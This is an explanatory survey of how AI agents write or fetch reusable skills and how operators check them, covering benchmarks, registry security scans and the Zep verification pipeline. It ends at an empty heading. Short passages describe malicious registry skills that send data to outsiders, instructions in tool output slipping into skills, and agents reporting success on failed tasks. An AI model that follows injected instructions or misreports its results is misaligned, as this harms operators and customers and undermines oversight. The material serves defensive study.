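# Quality checks and trust tiers for skills that AI agents write or acquire

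## What an agent's skills are and how it comes by new ones

A language model is a neural network that reads text and produces more of it. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and on its context, the limited amount of text it can read at once. An AI agent is a program built around such a model. The model proposes an action, such as looking up an order or sending an email, and the program carries it out through a tool and adds the result to the context. This repeats until the agent finishes the task or gives up. A skill is a reusable procedure, saved as text instructions and sometimes scripts, that an agent loads into its context when a task calls for it. People write many skills by hand, but agents now also write them from their own work or fetch them from public registries, and then follow them as instructions. Anyone who runs such an agent therefore has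 to decide which new skills it may use and what each one may do without a human's approval.

Without skills, an agent keeps nothing from its own successes, because every run begins with the same weights and the same prompt (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, *Learning by Doing*, 2026). *SoK*, a survey of the field by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a coding agent that has fixed one kind of bug a hundred times and still approaches the next one as if it were new. Further training on successful runs can build the routine into the weights, but this takes repeated rounds, ties the result to a single model, and is hard to inspect or undo. Giving the agent transcripts of earlier runs avoids the training, but transcripts are long, full of details specific to one case, and may contain data that the next user must not see. A skill keeps the procedure and, ideally, leaves out those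 details. It is stored as text outside the model, so a person can read, correct or delete it without changing the weights.

Jiang and colleagues formally define a skill as a tuple, S = (C, π, T, R). C is the applicability condition, a test of whether the skill suits the situation and the goal. π is the policy, which gives the steps in prose, code or both. T is the termination condition, which determines when the skill has finished, successfully or not. R is the interface, which consists of a name, the inputs and what the skill returns. A tool, by contrast, is a single action with a fixed interface, such as a function that issues a payment. A plan is used for one task and then discarded, and a stored memory records what happened rather than how to act. Li (2026) distinguishes tools from skills differently in another survey, *Dynamic Agent Skills*. For Li, the same Python function is a tool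 when somebody supplies it ready-made, and a skill when the agent proposes it, revises it from experience and verifies it before keeping it.

Skills are harder to check than tools. According to *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026), an operator can check a tool's inputs and outputs against a schema in advance, but can only partly verify a skill before use. The same three lines of prose can lead to different actions with a different model or customer.

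Suppose, as an invented example, that an online shop runs a customer-support agent. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The agent finds the order, which cost €40 and arrived six days ago, reads in the shop's policy that customers may claim for damaged goods within 30 days, pays the €40 back to the customer's card, sends a confirmation and closes the ticket. The customer later writes that the money has arrived. The record of this attempt, with its steps and its outcome, is a trace. From that one trace the agent writes itself a skill:

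```
---
name: refund-damaged-item
description: Refunds an order when a customer reports that an item arrived damaged.
---
1. Find the order by its number.
2. Refund the full price to the customer's card.
3. Send the customer a confirmation and close the ticket.
```

Every line of the procedure matches the case. But it omits the 30-day limit, because the limit made no difference at six days, and it doesn't cover customers who paid by gift card, bought three lamps and received one broken, or have already been refunded. Chalef and colleagues warn more generally that a procedure drawn from a single attempt may work only for that attempt, for instance because one step depends on a value specific to it.

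### The Agent Skills format

The refund skill follows the format in Agent Skills' *Specification*. A skill is a folder whose only required file is SKILL.md. That file starts with a header of labelled fields, followed by instructions in any form. The header must include a name and a description. The name can have up to 64 characters, using only lowercase letters, digits and hyphens, and must match the folder's name. The description covers what the skill does and when to use it, in up to 1,024 characters. Optional fields give the licence, the software the skill needs, free-form metadata such as an author or version number, and a list of tools that are pre-approved while the skill runs (an experimental field). The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates.

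Agents load skills in stages, which is known as progressive disclosure. At startup the agent reads only each skill's name and description, about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). When a task seems to match a description, the agent loads the whole body of SKILL.md, which has a recommended maximum of 5,000 tokens. It loads scripts and reference files only if the task requires them. A library of 200 skills therefore takes about 20,000 tokens at startup, whereas loading every body could take up to a million. However, the agent has to choose a skill based on a sentence or two by whoever wrote it. Jiang and colleagues regard this as the main risk of the design, since a wrong or incomplete description can lead the agent to pick the wrong skill or miss the right one.

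The standard includes a validator that checks that the header is valid and the name follows the rules. The refund skill would pass. The header has no dedicated field for the traces a skill is based on, its test results or its standing. Chalef and colleagues point out that the format also leaves open how to learn, verify, version or govern skills. Operators have to build those processes themselves.

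Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, launched skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December. On October 22, Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) announced the transfer of the standard's name, logo, GitHub organization and web domain to a body under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had co-founded with Block and OpenAI. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies, led by David Soria Parra and Mahesh Murag, maintain the standard as individuals. According to Jones in *Agent Skills*, the foundation's own account, a steering committee drawn from several companies will guide it. More than 70 agent platforms have adopted the format, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. At the time of the transfer, versioned releases and security guidance for people who write and install skills were still on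 a proposed roadmap.

### Learning a skill from past work

Voyager, an agent for the computer game Minecraft, is the historical starting point for agents that build their own skill libraries. Wang, Xie and colleagues (*Voyager*, 2023) built it on OpenAI's GPT-4 without changing the model's weights. One component proposed tasks suited to what the agent could already do, such as crafting a stone shovel. GPT-4 wrote a program for the task, the system ran it in the game, and GPT-4 used error messages and feedback from the game to revise it. After each round, a second instance of GPT-4 received the agent's state and the task, and judged whether the program had achieved the task. If so, Voyager added the program to its library, indexed by a description so the agent could find it later. If the agent was still stuck after four rounds, it moved on to another task. Voyager did not test whether a program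 would be useful for other tasks before storing it.

The simple rule worked well in this setting. Voyager obtained 63 different items within 160 rounds, 3.3 times as many as the agents that Wang and colleagues compared it with. They then moved it to a new world and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, with three attempts at each. Voyager succeeded in all twelve attempts, and a version without the library succeeded in eleven. In this very small sample, the library mostly reduced the number of rounds needed, for example from 36 to 19 for a diamond pickaxe.

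Removing the second GPT-4's verdict cut the number of items found by 73%. That figure overstates the admission rule's own contribution, because the same component also criticized failed programs and determined when the agent moved on. It also made mistakes, sometimes failing to recognize spider string in the agent's possession as proof that the agent had beaten a spider. Li and Badhe et al. both list Voyager's check as a unit test, which makes it sound more rigorous than it was. One language model was giving its opinion of another's work, although it did so after the program had run.

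Voyager also shows how an agent can build complex skills from simple ones. When GPT-4 wrote a new program, its context held relevant programs from the library, which the new program could call. A skill written while an earlier skill was in the agent's context is a descendant of that earlier skill, and may inherit its faults or compound them.

Current systems apply the same idea to office work, where a skill is usually prose. Chalef and colleagues describe Zep Agent Skills, a commercial service that their own company sells. It records each attempt as a trace and notes whether the outcome is supported by no evidence, by the agent's own report, or by confirmation from an independent party such as a tool, a person or a test suite. One language model drafts a skill and cites the recorded events that support each claim, and another checks the claims against those events. The service does not run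 the draft, because that would require a sandbox and the tool credentials of every customer's application, which the company considers impractical. Each program Voyager stored had itself succeeded once, whereas a skill drafted from a trace is only a model's summary of an attempt that succeeded. In the lamp example, the refund went well, but no one has yet observed an agent using the three lines written from it.

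### Fetching a skill from a registry

An agent or its operator can also acquire a skill someone else wrote. Jones reports that skills.sh, a popular public registry, listed a million skills within seven months, and that users had installed them nearly 280 million times. ClawHub, the registry for the agent framework OpenClaw, grew to more than 10,700 skills within weeks of its launch, according to Jiang and colleagues. Companies also run internal libraries. Engineers at the payments company Block share hundreds of skills, and employees at the marketing firm Brainlabs submit theirs for human review before the company distributes them.

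A downloaded skill may contain a specialist's knowledge, and earlier users may already have found its faults. In one benchmark that Jiang and colleagues cite, skills curated by people raised agents' pass rates, while skills that models wrote for themselves slightly lowered them. But a downloaded skill usually comes without the trace. The shop can reread the lamp case and see what its own skill left out. If it fetches a refund skill from a stranger, it gets a folder made for another firm's tools and returns policy, and the format doesn't require a record of how the skill was made. The stranger may also mean harm, and registries have carried malicious skills. The same library can hold both self-written and downloaded skills. OpenClaw encourages agents to extend themselves with their own code, and its users also install community skills.

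### From evidence to retirement

Surveys divide a skill's life into seven stages (Jiang and colleagues), eight (Li) or nine (Badhe and colleagues). Only the two longer lists include governance as a stage, and only Li's includes admission. For quality control, the stages that matter are, in order, evidence, draft, candidate, admission, use, revision and retirement.

For the refund skill, the evidence is the trace of the lamp case, and the draft is the text the agent writes from it. Once complete, the draft becomes a candidate, a skill that exists but that the agent may not yet use. The gate is the set of checks that decides whether a skill may move to a higher status, and admission is the decision to let the candidate into the library. Li considers admission the most important boundary in the cycle, because models can produce plausible skills with little effort and a library improves only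 if something filters them. The gate makes a false admission when it lets in a skill that does not help or that does harm, and a false rejection when it turns away one that is useful and safe. If the shop's gate rejects the refund skill because it lacks a date check, and the agent adds the check and tries again, the new attempt is called a resubmission.

An admitted skill may still be restricted by its trust tier, a named level that sets what the skill may do and how much human approval it needs. Operators divide the tiers in different ways. The limits apply to capabilities, the kinds of action a skill may cause, such as writing a file, sending a message or making a payment. On a low tier, the refund skill might prepare the refund and leave the payment to an employee. These limits apply for as long as the skill is in use, while the gate applies only when the skill's status may rise. Using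 the skill also produces new traces, which can justify promoting it to a higher tier or demoting it to a lower one.

A revised skill goes back to the gate, since the edited text is in effect a new candidate. A skill can also become wrong without being edited. If the shop shortens its claim period from 30 days to 14, a refund skill with the old limit now gives wrong instructions, even though its header is still perfect. Li therefore wants checks that operators can run again as tools, models and rules change. Retiring a skill removes it from the library but leaves the skills derived from it. If the agent wrote an exchange skill with the first refund skill in its context, the exchange skill may lack a date check too.

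### Well formed, helpful, safe

A check can test whether a skill is well formed, whether it helps, or whether it is safe. The answer to one of these questions reveals little about the other two.

Reading a skill is largely enough to tell whether it is well formed. A program can check the header and confirm that the files it refers to exist, and a reviewer can see whether the steps are complete and clear. Testing whether the skill helps requires comparing the agent's results with and without it, preferably on held-out tasks, which are tasks kept apart from those the skill came from. Suppose the shop sets aside 20 refund tickets, and the agent handles 12 correctly without the skill and 15 with it. The pass rates are 60% and 75%, and the difference, 15 percentage points, is the skill's lift. Counting how often the agent uses the skill can't replace this comparison because, as Li warns, frequent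 use does not show that a skill is useful.

Safety depends on what the skill can cause, including in cases the test tickets didn't cover. An agent follows a skill as instructions, and Chalef and colleagues note that it often does so with tools that alter data or move money. The refund skill could gain its 15 points because most tickets concern recent card purchases, and still refund a two-year-old order or refund the same order twice. A skill for wording apologies might be harmless but not improve the agent's work. A pass rate also doesn't show how serious a failure is. A refund skill that handles 19 tickets correctly and sends €4,000 to the wrong person on the twentieth still has a pass rate of 95%.

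## How often new skills fail to help or do harm

Every check on a candidate skill uses model calls and often an employee's time, and any check will reject some good skills. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how many candidates are useless or harmful. Several benchmarks from 2026 tested agents on the same tasks with and without skills, and the average effect of skills ranged from a large gain to a small loss.

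### Curated and public skills

The most favourable figures come from curated skills, which people have selected for quality and matched to the task. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 87 tasks in eight fields, and each task has fixed data and a program that decides whether the agent passed. The study tested 18 configurations, each pairing one model with one harness (the agent program built around the model). Each configuration attempted every task three times with skills and three times without. Curated skills raised the average pass rate by 16.6 percentage points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every configuration improved, by between 4.1 points (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) and 25.7 points (GLM 5.1). The strongest performer, GPT-5.5 in the OpenHands harness, went from 51.5% to 67.3%. Newer models have since replaced many of the 15 tested. The task set has also changed, and *Evolve Where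 It Matters* (2026) lists earlier versions with 85 and 86 tasks and warns against comparing scores across versions.

A skill picked at random from a registry would probably do worse than those Li and colleagues tested. Theirs came from the top quarter of a 12-point quality scale, on which the benchmark's skills average 10.1 and public skills 6.2. Their reviewers also rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The 16.6-point gain therefore shows how much good skills can help on tasks that call for them. Even with these skills, pass rates fell on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or four runs out of 54, so chance may explain some of these losses. In the runs that Li and colleagues read closely, the skill often prescribed a complicated procedure where a simpler one would have worked.

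In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched each of 98 public software engineering skills with a real code repository and had a model write ten requirements that the skill should help with. Agents in four configurations worked on each requirement once with the skill and once without, giving 3,920 pairs of runs. The average share of checks passed was 76.6% without the skill and 76.9% with it, and the outcome was identical in 69% of pairs.

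For each skill, Han and colleagues then tested whether its ten differences favoured one direction more than chance would explain. Four skills helped significantly, two did significant harm, and 92 had no significant effect. Skills among the 92 may still have an effect. One for the test tool Vitest gained 10.1 points on average, but its gains were too uneven across the ten requirements to be significant. Some of the six significant results may also be due to chance, since 98 tests at the usual 5% threshold can produce about five such results even if no skill has an effect. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) reanalysed the results for single configurations, and none of the helpful ones remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

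Details of the runs make some of the effects more credible. The most helpful skill, for a configuration library called Viper, raised the share of checks passed by 17.7 points. All 40 runs with the skill used the library that the requirements expected, compared with 20 of the 40 runs without it. The most harmful skill, on a Python programming technique, lowered the share passed by 16 to 19 points in all four configurations. Relevant advice can also do damage. One task asked for four workflow files in a folder named `ci/`. The skill contained a template for such a file, but the template's first line named a different folder, and the agent copied that folder too. The agent passed all 16 checks without the skill and two with it.

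In web development, the average effect of adding a skill was negative. Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, tested 31 public skills on 50 projects, each a chain of 20 tasks. Two annotators chose the 117 pairs in which the skill suited the project. Adding the skill to the prompt lowered the share of tasks that agents solved within two attempts by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model. The drop was statistically significant for three of the four models. The share of tasks solved rose in only 17% to 36% of pairs. Token use, which largely determines the cost of a run, rose by 72% to 91% for three models and by 394% for the fourth.

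Yang and Fan also ran a control, missing from the other two benchmarks, in which they replaced the matching skill with an irrelevant one of the same length. For Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 Coder, the irrelevant text caused most or all of the loss seen with the matching skill, which suggests that the extra length distracted them. The length had little effect on GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and their small losses came mostly from the content of the matching skill. The clearest losses, 4.0 to 10.7 points, were on easy tasks. An agent often fixes a first mistake by trying a different approach on its second attempt, and a skill that prescribes one approach can prevent that.

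### Skills that models write

Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills, in three configurations. The agent read the task and wrote a skill in one session without solving the task, then attempted it with that skill in a fresh session.

| Configuration | No skill | Self-written skill | Curated skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
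| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Self-written skills thus scored 8.1 to 11.5 points below no skill at all. Bad advice is only part of the reason. Li and colleagues read twelve runs with extreme results, and in ten of them the agent never opened the skill. In some Claude Code runs, writing the skill used up effort that should have gone into the task. Where agents did use their skills, they could follow an error without question. One skill declared that a 3D scan was in millimetres and hard-coded a conversion, and both agents that ran its script reported a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. (Li and colleagues later changed that test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so even this case is arguable.)

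The writer in that experiment had no trace to learn from. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills written from traces. It split the tasks in each of five domains in half. One model attempted the first half, another model (or sometimes the same one) condensed the successes and failures into a single skill, and the first model then used that skill on the other half. Six models used skills and five wrote them, which gave 150 combinations across the five domains, each scored over three runs. The skills raised performance by about 2.3 points on average, but lowered it in 25% of combinations, which is known as negative transfer. That share was 13% for spreadsheets and for software engineering, but 47% for ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Many of the losses were under two points and some are probably noise, but the largest was 5.7 points.

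The models that performed best on the tasks did not write the most useful skills. On spreadsheets, the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the most useful skills on average, while GPT-5.4, which scored highest there without skills, wrote the least useful. It was also hard to tell good skills from bad by reading them. When Huang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 pairs of skills and asked which would work better, it chose correctly 46.4% of the time, no better than chance. When the two skills differed by five points or more, it usually picked the worse one, choosing correctly only 15.8% of the time.

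*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses deliberately harder held-out tasks. Its 180 tasks cover six environments, such as code repair, data processing and scheduling, and are grouped into families of six that share a procedure. An agent learns from three tasks in each family, and a separate model call writes or revises a skill using the traces and test results. The skill library is then frozen for the other three tasks. One hides the need for the skill inside a broader request, one offers a tempting shortcut, and one requires several skills together.

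Gains on the learning tasks rarely carried over to new tasks. When the skill writer revised skills only after failures, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate on the learning tasks rose from 38.9% to 44.4%, and reached 48.9% when it repeated them with the finished library. Its success rate on the new tasks fell from 37.8% to 32.2%, a loss of five tasks out of 90. Across ten configurations, this method lowered success on new tasks by 2.6 points on average: success rose in one, stayed the same in one and fell in eight. Revising after every attempt gave an average gain of 0.4 points. Agents did better when they received condensed traces of the earlier attempts, succeeding on 37.6% of tasks against about 34.7% for agents with no memory. Lei and colleagues conclude that turning a trace into a skill often discards details the agent would have needed later.

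### Why the results differ

The gap between SkillsBench and the two coding benchmarks is more likely due to the selection of skills and tasks than to the choice of models, since several models appear in more than one benchmark. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 17.2 points in SkillsBench and lost 2.0 in web development. Kimi K2.6 gained 20.6 points in SkillsBench but changed by less than one point in either harness of SWE-Skills-Bench. SkillsBench used highly rated skills, on tasks that reviewers kept because skills mattered there. Its agents opened a skill when they judged it relevant, while Yang and Fan put the skill's main file into every prompt, whether or not the task needed it.

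Who wrote the skill also matters, but human-written skills are not always better than model-written ones. Public skills written by outsiders helped little in SWE-Skills-Bench, while skills that models wrote from traces produced modest gains in the study by Huang and colleagues. Models may do much better with repeated testing. *CoEvoSkills* (2026) describes a method in which a model revises its skills in response to a verifier, and reports gains of about 40 points on SkillsBench tasks for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Those gains are larger than the gains from curated skills, although the task sets differ. They would mean less if the method had refined its skills on the same tasks used to score it. The self-written skills that did worst in SkillsBench were written without traces or tests.

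The same skill can also help one model and hurt another. In the web development study, a database skill raised Claude Sonnet 4's score by 33 points on one project and lowered DeepSeek's and Qwen's by 22 points each. Across all pairs, a skill's effect on one model had almost no correlation with its effect on another, and Han and colleagues found much the same. Small effects measured on few tasks would produce low correlations anyway, so these figures may exaggerate how much a skill's effect depends on the model. The Vitest skill gives clearer evidence that the benefit depends on what the agent would do without the skill. It raised GPT-5.4 mini's score by 41 points because that model usually failed to install the test tool without it. The other three configurations nearly always installed the tool unprompted, and the skill had no consistent benefit for them.

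Studies that move skills between models mostly find more good than harm:

- In *SkillMentor* (2026), which trained skills with each of eight models and tried them on all eight, every combination beat no skill.
- *SkillGen* (2026) reports that 70% of 120 transfers between models did no harm and 42% gained more than five points.
- *OpenSkill* (2026) gave four weaker models skills that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced by three methods, and one method's skills left them worse off than having none.
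- On one set of office questions in *WikiSkill* (2026), a small model's skills lowered its own score from 30.2% to 28.5% but raised a larger model's from 42.1% to 52.9%.

An operator therefore cannot assume that a skill tested on one model will work on another, even a stronger one.

The remaining difference is how new the test tasks are. Huang and colleagues drew their held-out tasks from the same pool as the learning tasks and found a small average gain. Lei and colleagues changed the circumstances, and the gain mostly disappeared. Even a change of user can lower performance. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), moving a skill for handling PDF files from one professional role to another lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Everyday use is harder still because the agent must pick the right skill itself, while most benchmarks supply it. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes tests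 in which the agent must choose from an installed library, with or without memories of earlier work.

### Vulnerable and malicious skills in registries

Evidence on whether skills are safe comes mainly from surveys of registries. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025, removed duplicates, near-empty files and other unsuitable entries, and scanned the remaining 31,132. The scanner combines fixed rules for code with language-model analysis of the text. It looks for 14 patterns, including hidden instructions, code that collects passwords, and software dependencies without a fixed version.

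The scanner found at least one pattern in 26.1% of skills. Patterns that could send data to outsiders appeared in 13.3%, and patterns that gave the skill more access than its purpose required appeared in 11.8%. Skills with scripts had about twice the odds of a match as skills with only instructions.

A skill that the scanner flags may be harmless. Liu and colleagues use "vulnerability" for deliberate malice, careless code that someone else could exploit, and risky habits that may never hurt anyone, and they state that their scanner cannot reliably tell these apart. A dependency without a fixed version counts as a vulnerability because its owner could later release a harmful update. So does sending data to an outside address, which a refund skill has to do if the shop uses an external payment company. Skills for security testing had the highest rate, 67.4%, in part because they are meant to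 probe systems. When people checked a sample of the scanner's positive results, about one in eight was wrong.

Confirmed malice is much rarer. Liu and colleagues found patterns in 5.2% of skills that they believe strongly suggest malicious intent. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a separate survey, confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. The two samples differ, and confirmation requires stronger evidence, so the second survey will have missed some malicious skills. Both surveys can also miss skills that a marketplace or author has already taken down. Liu and colleagues dropped 7,353 entries whose repositories no longer existed, and they suspect that malicious skills were overrepresented among them. Even at 0.16%, a registry of a million skills would contain about 1,600 malicious ones, and installing just one could do serious damage.

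### Six kinds of bad skill

The failures in these studies and the risks of learning from a trace suggest six kinds of bad skill. The examples are invented and continue the online shop case.

| Kind | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Useless | The agent does just as well without it | It tells the agent to read the message carefully and find the order, which the agent already does |
| Wrong | It contains a false fact or a bad instruction | It allows claims for 30 days after the shop has cut the period to 14 |
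| Overfitted to one case | It works for the case it came from and fails on others | It always refunds the full price, because the first customer had bought a single lamp |
| Leaking private data | It contains confidential details or passes them on | It quotes the lamp customer's name and address as a model case |
| Unsafe | It can cause serious harm, although nobody intended any | It pays without checking whether the customer has already had a refund |
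| Malicious | Its author designed it to do harm | It sends customers' details to its author while processing refunds normally |

These kinds of bad skill overlap. A skill that contains one customer's address is probably overfitted as well as leaking. In SkillsBench, the clearest success for a self-written skill came from one that was effectively an answer key for a single task. Whether a skill is useless also depends on the agent, as the Vitest skill showed. Whether it is unsafe or malicious depends on its author's intent, which the text may not reveal, but the shop loses the same amount of money in both cases.

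None of these studies counted all six kinds in one sample, so adding their percentages would not give an overall rate of bad skills. The benchmarks mainly detect useless, wrong and overfitted skills, since those lower the pass rate on new tasks or leave it unchanged. They can miss the other three kinds. For example, a malicious skill may do its advertised job well because its author wants people to keep it installed.

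## Checking a new skill's evidence, form and content

Measuring whether a skill helps takes many agent runs, so it makes sense to start with checks that use less compute. These examine the trace behind a skill and the text and scripts in its folder, and at most run a script on its own. Zep Agent Skills is a good example because by default it admits skills without running them or asking a person to approve them, so it relies heavily on these checks. Both the description and the test results come from its makers, Chalef and colleagues.

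### Which outcomes count as evidence

An agent may report success on a task it has failed. Zep therefore stores the reported outcome separately from its verification, and the strength of a verification depends on who submitted it. Anything an agent submits counts as a self-report, even if the agent claims it is stronger. The operator must register a tool or an outside system, such as a test suite, before its verdicts count, and a person needs permission to verify outcomes. A success can support a new skill only if one of these independent parties has confirmed it. If two verifications of a trace conflict, Zep does not automatically admit skills from that trace.

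In the lamp case, the closed ticket is only the agent's own report, and the customer has no permission to verify outcomes. Suppose the shop has registered its payment system as a verifier, and that system confirms a €40 refund to the right card. The trace is now a verified success, but the payment system has confirmed only that the money moved. It would also have confirmed a refund for a lamp bought two years ago. Chalef and colleagues acknowledge that Zep authenticates the origin of a verification but doesn't prove that the verification is true. For better evidence, the shop would need a verifier that also checks refunds against the returns policy.

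Zep groups an attempt with its retries and counts the group as one piece of support. If the agent mistypes the order number, fails and then succeeds on a second try, that counts as one supporting case. Three customers with three broken lamps would count as three. Failed attempts stay in the material for contrast, and a skill may cite them in a warning, but they cannot support a step in the procedure.

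*SKILLSVOTE* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a trace into subtasks, each with one goal and one main source of evidence, and records whether each succeeded and what caused the result. Only a successful subtask in which the agent discovered something reusable may change the library. The system can therefore learn from part of a trace, which Zep lists as future work. However, the agent that did the task also makes these judgments, in a continuation of the same session, although it sees the benchmark's test results. Zep's rule about who may verify an outcome guards against this kind of self-assessment.

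### From trace to cited draft

Once a trace is closed, a model summarizes it and cites a recorded event for every claim. Code removes any claim it cannot match to an event. The system uses the summary only to choose relevant traces, never as evidence. A model acting as the Reflector then proposes a change to the library, such as a new skill, an edit or a merger of two skills. The Reflector fills in fields for when to use the skill, when not to use it, preconditions, steps, stop conditions and known failures. Code then checks that the event cited for each claim exists.

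For the refund skill, step 2 would cite the payment and step 3 the confirmation email. Since only one case supports the skill, stricter checks apply. The procedure may not contain identifiers from that case, and its stated scope may not include tools or environments that don't appear in the evidence. A draft that extended the procedure to gift cards, using a tool the agent had never called, should fail.

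The missing 30-day limit is harder to catch. The trace records the agent reading the returns policy, so the Reflector could have added the limit as a precondition and cited that event. But it was not required to, because fields may stay empty. Checking citations tests whether each statement in a skill has support, so it does not detect important omissions.

Citations are also useful after a skill is admitted. If the shop deletes the lamp customer's trace, every skill that cites it immediately becomes unavailable, and Zep schedules a repair. A system that kept only the finished SKILL.md file could not tell which skills relied on the trace.

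### Scanners and a second model

One scanner checks the draft before the next model reads it, and another checks the finished file. Both combine fixed rules with a model. They look for details of individual cases, such as names, passwords and private web addresses, and for instructions that came from tool output. Such instructions can get into a draft because traces contain text written by outsiders. If a supplier's web page includes an instruction for retailers to refund the delivery charge as well, a model could turn it into a step, although nobody at the shop had decided on it. Zep instructs its models to treat everything in a trace as data, and the scanners are a second safeguard. A draft goes no further if a scanner rejects it. Chalef and colleagues don't report how often the scanners are wrong.

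The Curator, the model role that checks the draft's claims, also decides what to do with the proposal. It compares the draft with current skills so a weaker rewrite doesn't replace one that works. Chalef and colleagues separate writing from checking, though one model call could do both, because checking claims is a narrower task than writing a procedure and separate verdicts leave a record for later audits. The two roles can use different models. If the same model fills both, it may overlook the same thing twice.

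### Admission and approval

The Curator returns related changes as a group, and admission applies all of them or none. Suppose new traces show that the shop now allows only 14 days for claims. One run might produce a corrected refund skill and a note that the exchange skill conflicts with the new rule. A reviewer cannot approve the corrected skill without the note, and the exchange skill stays out of search until someone resolves the conflict.

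Before admitting a skill, Zep checks whether its evidence has been verified, its stated range of use, any conflicts, and the results of any tests that the operator requires and must run. A candidate that fails one of the first three checks waits for a person to review it, but Zep rejects the whole group if a test fails. In automatic mode, candidates that pass go straight into the library. This mode is the default because it lets a new procedure help on the next run. In manual mode, a person approves each candidate. Operators can also combine the two modes, for example by requiring approval only for skills that use certain tools. Approval must come from an authenticated person, and a program's access key is not enough.

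The three-line refund skill would probably pass all of these checks, because it has a verified outcome, each step matches an event, and it contains no personal data. In automatic mode, Zep would place it on the lowest maturity tier, but the agent could still use it for the next customer without a date check. If the shop requires approval for every skill that makes payments, an employee first sees the draft next to its evidence and may notice the missing date check. Zep's checks should therefore be better at stopping invented steps and leaked data than at finding omissions.

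### Format rules and model judges

Badhe and colleagues represent a pre-admission check as a function V(s), which is 1 if skill s passes and 0 if it fails. Many ways of computing V(s) need only the skill's folder, so they also work for downloaded skills that come without an execution trace.

The check that needs the least compute is a set of format rules, which runs in milliseconds and uses no model. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) applied about 50 such rules to 145 skills from company repositories and public catalogues. The rules cover header fields, the length of the description, sections on prerequisites and troubleshooting, and similar features. Each violation lowers the score, and a skill passes with 70 points out of 100. Of the 145 skills, 94.5% passed, but only 48.9% reached 80 points. Almost all (99.3%) failed to list their tools in the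 header, and 97.9% had no section on limitations. The open standard requires neither, so these two figures reflect the strictness of the rules more than carelessness by the people who wrote the skills.

Format rules find missing files and fields, but they don't test what the text means. An instruction to "handle errors appropriately" satisfies the rule on errors because it contains the right words, but it doesn't tell the agent what to do. Kevin and colleagues therefore also had a language model score each skill on nine criteria, including whether the instructions are specific and whether a realistic request would lead an agent to the skill. On this test, 86.2% passed. The rankings from the two sets of scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.14, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The scores measure different things, and the rule-based scores are so close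 together that small differences change the order, so the low correlation doesn't make either score wrong. Neither score shows what happens when an agent has the skill. The agent may never open it, may run its script with the wrong inputs, or may misread the result.

Reviewing a skill with a model takes little more than one call, but the score depends on which model is the judge. Three judges differed by about 1.5 points on a 10-point scale, though they ranked the skills in much the same order, so an operator who replaces the judge should set the pass mark again. *SkillEval* (2026) cites broader findings that some model judges change their preference when two candidates swap places, and that some score a program differently after edits that leave its behaviour unchanged.

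A judge's reliability also depends on the question it is asked. When Huang and colleagues asked a model which of two skills would work better, its answers were no better than chance. *EvoSpatial* (2026), which develops skills for spatial reasoning, reports that a Gemma4-31B judge agreed with people on 84% of the cases about skills and accepted 9% of the unsupported uses of a skill. The models and tasks differ, but deciding whether a record supports a claim is probably easier than predicting how another model will perform. Zep asks its Curator to check claims against records. If the Curator did as well as the *EvoSpatial* judge, it would still accept about one unsupported claim in eleven.

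### Unit tests in a sandbox

Running a skill's script can reveal crashes and wrong results that a reader misses. The operator needs a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes cannot affect real accounts, and a refund script also needs a mock payment system. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026), a catalogue of design patterns, describes a framework that checks a program's syntax, interface, mock run and result type before adding it to the library. *SKILLFOUNDRY* (2026), which builds skills from scientific resources, gives each candidate a quick test command where possible, and its registry distinguishes untested, repaired and verified skills. Passing weak tests may mean little. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) warns that a function may pass generated tests merely because it doesn't fail immediately.

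*MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that creates, evaluates and registers skills in a loop. When no existing skill fits, the agent writes a SKILL.md file and any scripts and tests the skill needs. The system runs the tests in a sandbox and registers the skill only if they pass. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message, edits the skill and tries again. A skill package without tests gets only weaker checks, such as a trial execution and feedback from the run it came from.

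In practice, the weaker checks applied to nearly every skill. Li lists unit tests as this system's means of verification, but only 4 of the 50 packages the system created for SkillsBench tasks contained any, and 45 consisted of a SKILL.md file alone. The system also wrote the tests itself, so a misunderstood rule can appear in both a skill and its tests. If the agent wrongly believes that every damaged item qualifies for a refund, it is unlikely to write a test with a two-year-old order.

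On the 47 tasks for which Lin and colleagues' agent created a skill, its average score rose from 74.9% to 85.2%. But they tested each skill on the task it came from, and too few packages had tests for the tests to explain much of the gain. With one skill that got through the loop, for a simulated heating system, the agent succeeded in only one of five runs, compared with four of five without it. The skill's calibration routine had suited the random noise in the original run and was less reliable in new ones. Creating a skill took a median of 364,000 tokens and 156 seconds, and Lin and colleagues don't report the tokens or time used for testing separately.

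### A profile of side effects

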